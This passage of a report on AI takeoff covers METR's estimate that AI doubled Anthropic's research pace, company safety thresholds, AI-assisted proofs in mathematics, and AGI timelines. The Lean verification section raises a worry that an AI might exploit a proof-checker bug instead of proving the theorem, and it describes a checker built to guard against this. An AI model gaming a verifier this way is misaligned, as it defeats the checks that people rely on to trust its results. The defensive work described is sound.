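The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of which models to include and how to build the scale. Combining many benchmarks into one index requires an assumption about how difficult their tasks are relative to each other, and the same recent gains can look large or small depending on that assumption. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ran from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

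The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a worse guide to real progress. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

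METR's overall conclusion of a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks doesn't depend only on the index. Most of the team reached it after seeing other internal evidence, and they wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This seems a fair summary of the public evidence too. The index makes some acceleration likely, but it can't establish on its own that the factor is 2 rather than 1.4.

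### Computing power, hiring or AI

Training compute was already growing in the earlier period, so the old rate of progress included its effect. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR had internal figures for training compute and was confident that it hadn't. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the finding in the same terms.

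One researcher thought hiring, rather than AI, was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

The 80% refers to the *increase* in pace. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. By the two formulas above, researchers would have to be between 2.6 and 5.8 times as productive to reach that pace. If the true multiplier was only 1.4, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3. So AI may have caused most of the acceleration without doubling the pace of progress by itself.

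### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing, so readers can't check the 80% figure.

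Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

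Mowshowitz thinks the hidden evidence is stronger than the published index. He may be right, since METR saw that evidence and still settled on a factor of about 2. But METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Publishing more would let outsiders examine the disagreement but might not resolve it. METR also has to protect its access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect what companies show it in future.

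### Well-specified tasks

The twofold estimate is for tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. AI companies can train models on these tasks more easily because they can reward correct answers automatically. Researchers must also decide what to try next, which can be harder even when an experiment has a clear result. If models are improving twice as fast at gradable tasks but no faster at making these decisions, the index will show a doubling in the rate of improvement, while overall research ability will be improving less than twice as fast.

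METR says the link between its benchmark results and wider real-world ability is uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of the tasks. This makes the newest models the hardest to measure, although they matter most for detecting a change of pace. One example of saturation is CORE-Bench, a research benchmark that asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, which is much easier to mark than finding a new result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate of AI systems in general rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

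### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Several AI companies have a reason to measure the speed-up, because they have promised particular safeguards once AI contributes enough to research. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. Either a model becomes able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as making as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate.

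Zinner sets out the conditions for the doubling:

- Anthropic must observe it *or expect it*.
- The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
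- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

The policy distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling researchers' productivity, which would be far too easy to reach. AI doesn't have to double the pace by itself. If AI raises it to 1.7 times the baseline and better hiring supplies the rest of a doubling, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the threshold could still apply.

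### The August report and METR's criticism

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress and helped more with engineering than with research judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explained the new threshold and reported that the company's leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models had been important in sustaining the faster trend.

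The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

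METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR therefore mainly criticised how Anthropic presented a close call, since a reader of the public report could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

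### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic changed its public position over about two weeks in the filings for its public share offering. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had happened before, and that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

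The day before, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the model didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. Cotra had gone further on 6 November, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Several forecasters also brought forward their dates for more advanced AI after the assessment.

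It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark score comes after the research that produced the model, and Anthropic may need several models to establish a new trend. The company writes that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". If it waited for a confirmed doubling, the research it meant to govern would already be well under way.

But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted such forecasts from METR's assessment. A company could therefore declare a threshold met early out of caution, or dispute for months that it expects such acceleration.

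Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

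The other two leading American companies have comparable thresholds in their safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, but set them at different levels.

| Company and version | Pace of progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline, observed or expected | All its research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost |
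| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team working on improving AI, at comparable cost |

OpenAI's entries in the table are for its highest risk level, Critical. A lower level, High, covers AI that helps researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. High is based on the labour AI adds, and a company could reach it well before the pace of progress doubled.

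The fivefold requirement is far stricter than Anthropic's. Meeting it would take an uplift of about 19 by Kwa's formula, or about 81 by Cotra's model with *a* at one half. Google DeepMind's version has no number, so people could agree that progress was 1.4 times as fast and still disagree about whether it was "substantially" faster. Even if all three companies improved at the same rate, they might report crossing their thresholds years apart. Their announcements can't serve as a common milestone unless the companies also publish the multiplier and the baseline they used.

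### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of the company's staff on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence. The people who answer such a poll may be the ones who use AI most, and they have no record of how long the same work would have taken without it. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

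Even a better-run survey would have to decide whether to ask about speed, value or both. METR (2026) distinguished the two in a survey of AI users. Speed is how much less time a task takes, while value is what the person's team or managers would care about. Suppose AI takes an hour to produce a chart of a project's dependencies that would take 25 hours by hand. The task is 25 times faster, but if the chart is worth only half an hour of ordinary work, the researcher would have gained more by spending the hour on other work. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build roughly similar tools that they would never have written by hand.

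In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research long before it automated everything.

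### Measures companies could publish

Code output is one alternative to asking people how fast they feel. Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person as in 2021–2024 by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the next quarter and 8 times as much in the one after. Kwa worked out what the last figure would mean for labour uplift if a line of code were worth as much as before. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and code output has grown by a factor of *M*, the simplest model gives

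*L* = *M*^*β*

With *β* at one half, *L* is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

One objection is that more code may be of little use if researchers have no time to plan or interpret experiments. Kwa accounted for this by varying how easily coding can substitute for other research work, and the result barely changed.

| How easily code substitutes for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
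|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

When AI speeds up coding, researchers change how much time they spend on it. If extra code is of little use, they spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase in output implies that AI has made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive and freed a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, and the same increase implies a smaller speed-up per hour. Companies could find out which case applies by recording how researchers divide their time.

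The original share of time spent coding matters much more. The uplift would be 1.9 if *β* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 4.3 if it were 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle of what colleagues found reasonable, which is weak support for a number that affects the result this much.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable work. If Anthropic's code became longer by the same factor, Kwa's range for uplift falls to about 1.8–2.1, before allowing for code that people write only because it has become easy or enjoyable. After weighing these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. By Kwa's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

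Outsiders would learn more from combining these measures than from any one alone. Companies could publish the date each important model became available to staff, its scores on tests that aren't saturated, and the growth of their training compute and research headcount over the same period. Outsiders could then estimate the pace of progress and subtract the effect of at least some causes other than AI. If companies also recorded working time and audited samples of code for quality, Kwa's method would provide a separate estimate of labour uplift. A large gap between the two estimates would show that an assumption about computing power, coding or the difficulty of new discoveries was wrong.

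Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic objected to publishing more of METR's evidence for that reason. A company could delay reporting them to protect its lead, but the delay would have to be short. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, figures published six months late would miss what was previously a year's worth of progress.

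## Acceleration of science outside AI

AI could speed up other sciences, and forecasters treat this as a milestone in several senses. In the weakest sense, AI solves a famous problem. In a stronger sense, AI raises a field's rate of discovery so that, for example, ten years of progress takes two. In the strongest sense, AI does everything from choosing a question to testing the answer.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the strongest version PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement." It would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A field could progress much faster long before AI reached that level, with AI choosing the experiments and people still carrying them out.

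AI can also solve a famous problem without speeding up its field. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that a solution would not radically change weather or climate modelling, because people already know how well their simulations work (Tao, 2026). He saw the problem's value in the new mathematics people might develop while solving it, and thought a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution five days later.

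### Four mathematical results of 2026

An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which says that the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points in a plane, grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced the result on 20 May, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) places the proof of the Riemann hypothesis exactly six months after that announcement.

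The Jacobian conjecture was that any polynomial map invertible near every point is invertible everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample on 20 July. He constructed it with help from the AI model Fable 5 after a friend raised the question during the World Cup final, according to 李佳 (Li Jia) in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*. Other researchers soon confirmed the counterexample by symbolic, numerical and exact calculation.

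The counterexample can be checked by hand. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, which has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Finding such a map is much harder. For this map to meet the conjecture's conditions, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

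Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The efficient methods mathematicians already had could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are, and grows no faster than a polynomial in them.

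The same release settled two problems that Kalai had set for open online collaborations in 2010 and 2015. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polytope. The conjecture turned out to be false. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes the proofs in the release as machine-checked. OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work on the Hirsch conjecture.

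The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, after months of work with Anthropic's Claude. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain construction.

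AI supplied some of the central ideas for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but an expert had chosen the approach. The several hundred results OpenAI had released in October needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of them came from a single prompt.

### What a computer check establishes

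Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
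- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof.

The last of these matters more now that AI is good at finding software bugs. Lean relies on a small core program to check proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike that year in bugs found in that core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

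A Lean check covers only the Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can therefore be correct even if the computer checked a different argument from the one people read.

A proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about a related fluid equation came first and the Riemann proof, whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, came last. AI can also help make proofs easier to understand. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, which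 makes the proof easier to study but still leaves a lot to read.

### Why mathematics moved first

A computer can check proofs reliably and with little compute, which makes it easier to train models to write them, as with other well-specified tasks. A trained model can then make thousands of attempts, and people need to look only at those that pass.

Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so a company can buy more progress by buying more computing power. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work used 10,000 AI agents and 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, over 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown explains that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI runs many agents in parallel. This is much faster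 than one long train of thought but less efficient, because no agent has the whole context.

Companies have also chosen to concentrate on mathematics. OpenAI timed its proof of the fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes AI companies as investing heavily in pure mathematics as a benchmark for reasoning. Other subjects might have advanced sooner with the same attention, though money alone can't make their results as easy to check as those in mathematics.

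### Experimental science

Much of the time in experimental work is spent on steps that faster thinking can't shorten. If a project needs one year of thought and five years of experiments, AI that does all the thinking instantly makes the project only 1.2 times as fast. AI could speed it up further by choosing experiments so well that fewer are needed, but someone would still have to run those.

The best controlled laboratory evidence is discouraging. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. That doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial also tested whether AI can guide novices, whereas a research group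 would pair it with skilled technicians or robots.

In drug development, much of the work comes after the idea. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. Larger trials have to follow patients for longer, and more computing power won't make the disease progress faster.

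A jump in mathematics like the one in 2026 is weak evidence that medicine will soon see one too. Fields where simulations are accurate, or where robots can run cheap experiments in parallel, should fall between mathematics and medicine.

### Measuring the rate of discovery

Counting papers is the easiest way to measure whether science is speeding up, and probably the worst. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, reaching 40,363, but that doesn't mean science became twice as fast. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising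 despite author cap* (November 2026). Any later change in the count will partly reflect the limit.

Counting results instead of papers doesn't solve the problem. Williams counts 706 significant results in OpenAI's October release, while Torres cites a Quanta figure of 377. The two counts may differ in what they treat as one result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, sorts 188 papers into 103 families. It says that the results were at different stages of verification, and that some of those without a Lean proof "could have issues".

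Experts could instead compare pairs of results from before and after AI became useful, without knowing how they were found. This would account for the results' importance, but it would be slow. In March, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether Alpöge's proof contains ideas useful elsewhere. The rankings would have to wait until specialists had digested each proof, which could take a year.

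The time from an idea to a verified finding is a more promising measure, but it depends a lot on the starting point. The hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, while Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. Verification took one day after he released the proof. A measure based only on successes would also ignore the problems AI tried and failed to solve.

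A better test would be to list open problems in advance, have experts weight them by importance, and record what share AI solves each year and how much human time and computing power that takes. Kalai's two problems come close to this, since he chose them long before AI could attempt them. In experimental fields, the test would have to count only findings that other laboratories had reproduced.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

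Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). The AI would have to invent the theory, whereas Alpöge and Claude started from a precise statement of what they had to prove. Physicists could check the AI's answer because the correct theory is already known.

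Running the test fairly would be difficult. A single later document in the training data could give away the answer, and so could a prompt that hints at the right idea, such as curved space. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so an AI capable of the insight might still fail because it had too little training data. If it succeeded, people could still argue about how much of the work Einstein had done before the cutoff, since he had published special relativity in 1905 and had begun to extend it to gravity.

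General relativity is also an unusually convenient case, because astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. An AI could check its new theory against that discrepancy without any new observations. Most discoveries in biology or chemistry depend on decisive data that still has to be collected. Repeating the test with many discoveries and different cut-off dates would reduce the influence of luck and leaks, but the test still wouldn't cover experimental work.

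### What mathematics says about takeoff

AI helped to produce mathematical results that had eluded every human expert, while economic growth remained normal and AI still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Such results can therefore come before general superhuman capability or a visible economic boom. They would also add little to growth directly. People couldn't sell a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the Hirsch disproof to have limited practical relevance, partly because working software doesn't follow the idealised method it concerns.

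The results also came with little warning. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus forecasts put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. If forecasters can be this wrong about a precisely defined problem that experts have studied for generations, their dates for vaguer milestones should have wide error bars.

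People disagree about how far the success will spread. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams takes this possibility seriously but suggests the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

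Both could be right about different kinds of work. Some parts of AI research can be scored by a computer, and others depend on judgement. METR found the clearest speed-up in the parts a computer can score. Rapid progress in mathematics led Patel to bring forward his date for superintelligence even before the Riemann proof. If easy checking explains most of that progress, the next large gains should come in areas such as algorithm design, and subjects that rely on slow experiments or contested judgements should lag well behind. If AI has become better at reasoning in general, those subjects should also start to speed up soon, at least in the parts that don't have to wait for experiments.

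## Superhuman general capability as the end point

A capability takeoff ends only when AI is superhuman at nearly everything people do with their minds. AI that proves theorems no mathematician could prove is superhuman in only one subject. Forecasters disagree about where the end point lies.

### Where the end markers lie

Shane Legg sets the lowest bar. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would give the AI a large set of tasks and require typical human performance on every one. If it passed, a team with full access to its internals would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. If they found none, Legg would call it AGI for most practical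 purposes.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI across ten cognitive domains against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, and long-term memory storage is a critical weakness. A percentage shows progress better than a pass or fail does, but it can hide a severe gap. If the domains count equally, a system that stored no long-term memories could still score 90% but would fail Legg's test.

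Hassabis, Legg's fellow founder, sets a much higher standard, telling Big Technology that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". That includes inventing a theory like general relativity, as in his 1911 test. Legg calls this level "full AGI" and treats it as a later milestone, because AI that can do what people typically do may still lack whatever made Einstein exceptional. The two founders could therefore give very different dates for "AGI" while expecting the same events.

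Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the test in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once, but not necessarily all of them, with half of the country's AI computing power.

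Superintelligence is the hardest to define. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as significantly more capable across the board than AI at the level of the median human, and sets no exact threshold. Legg says that every definition he has tried had significant problems. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For its research version, a "superintelligent AI researcher", it measures ability in standard deviations from the median researcher:

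*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × *s*(best human)

If the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9.3 standard deviations above it. Only about one person in 10^20 would be that good, and far fewer than 10^20 people have ever lived. The definition is exact, but nobody could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with real people.

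### A mathematician that can't learn and a desk worker without hands

Suppose a system surpasses every mathematician and handles most short tasks well, but can't learn a new job over several months. It isn't even minimal AGI by Legg's standard. He points out that people starting a job have to learn as they go, and said in December 2025 that AI was still poor at this. The system isn't AGI by Hassabis's standard either. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* lists continual learning among the abilities he thinks are missing.

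It is less clear whether such a system could be Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because of the three months of preparation. A company could use that time to train the system on the details of each job, then retrain it whenever the job changed. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that, for AI research, regular retraining, huge stores of files and lessons from many deployed copies might compensate for the inability to learn continually. If so, a system could become a Superhuman AI Researcher and start building its successors while still failing Legg's test. Legg's milestone, despite having the lowest bar, could then arrive after the fastest part of the takeoff had begun.

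Now suppose another system does all desk work as well as the best professionals but can't do any physical work. It would pass the test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which counts only remote jobs. It would probably be minimal AGI too, though Legg's team might find that it lacks everyday skills that desk jobs rarely need. One of his examples is recognizing that the car that looks smaller in a picture is actually bigger but further away.

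A system could match today's best physicists and still fall short of Hassabis's standard, because they may not include another Einstein. It could also meet the 95% threshold while failing in a few of the most creative occupations. An AI that can only do desk work can't mend a roof or lift a patient, so by the AI Futures Project's definition a capability takeoff could be nearly over while people still did almost all physical work.

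### The time between milestones

A forecast of the time between an early marker and an end marker is a forecast of takeoff speed. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a much faster takeoff, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

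That scenario starts from a "superhuman coder", a higher bar than Automated Coder. Such an AI is as productive as an AI company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, surpasses the best researchers, and finally surpasses everyone at nearly everything.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the sequence is similar but usually takes longer. The difference comes mainly from how quickly AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improved. If the first doubling takes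 six months, five doublings take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one.

The new model also includes growth in computing power, which shortens the takeoff. Its results vary widely. In 38% of simulations, research taste alone was enough to make successive doublings faster. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three, compared with 26% and 43% in the model. He raised the second figure mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. By February 2026, the median gap was about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland.

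### The November 2026 update

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason they changed their forecast was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

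| Method | Date for Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
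| Davidson's simple model, if software can keep improving itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The fourth method gives July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier and December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate.

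The dates are close together, but they are not independent, because several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. A single error could therefore shift more than one of them. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff may overstate their uplift. Most of the simple methods, however, leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make the dates earlier.

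The last method is the most elaborate and perhaps the most fragile. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different assumptions, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, so the remaining simulations are unusual. If the model's structure is wrong, and not just its inputs, they may be a poor guide to what happens next. The predicted date also moves later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

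Lifland and colleagues published the update quickly because they thought it was urgent. They say it may contain modelling errors, but probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. They tried to work out why the model's predictions had been so far off but couldn't reach a firm answer.

The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also requires estimating how skill at AI research translates into skill at everything else. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project called its method for this step "very rough", and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. The 35–65% estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

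Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks the update went in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

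The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) in April and May. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. For experts, multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later, probably in the late 2050s.

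The panel was also forecasting a different event. To meet its definition of AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The date counts only if more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

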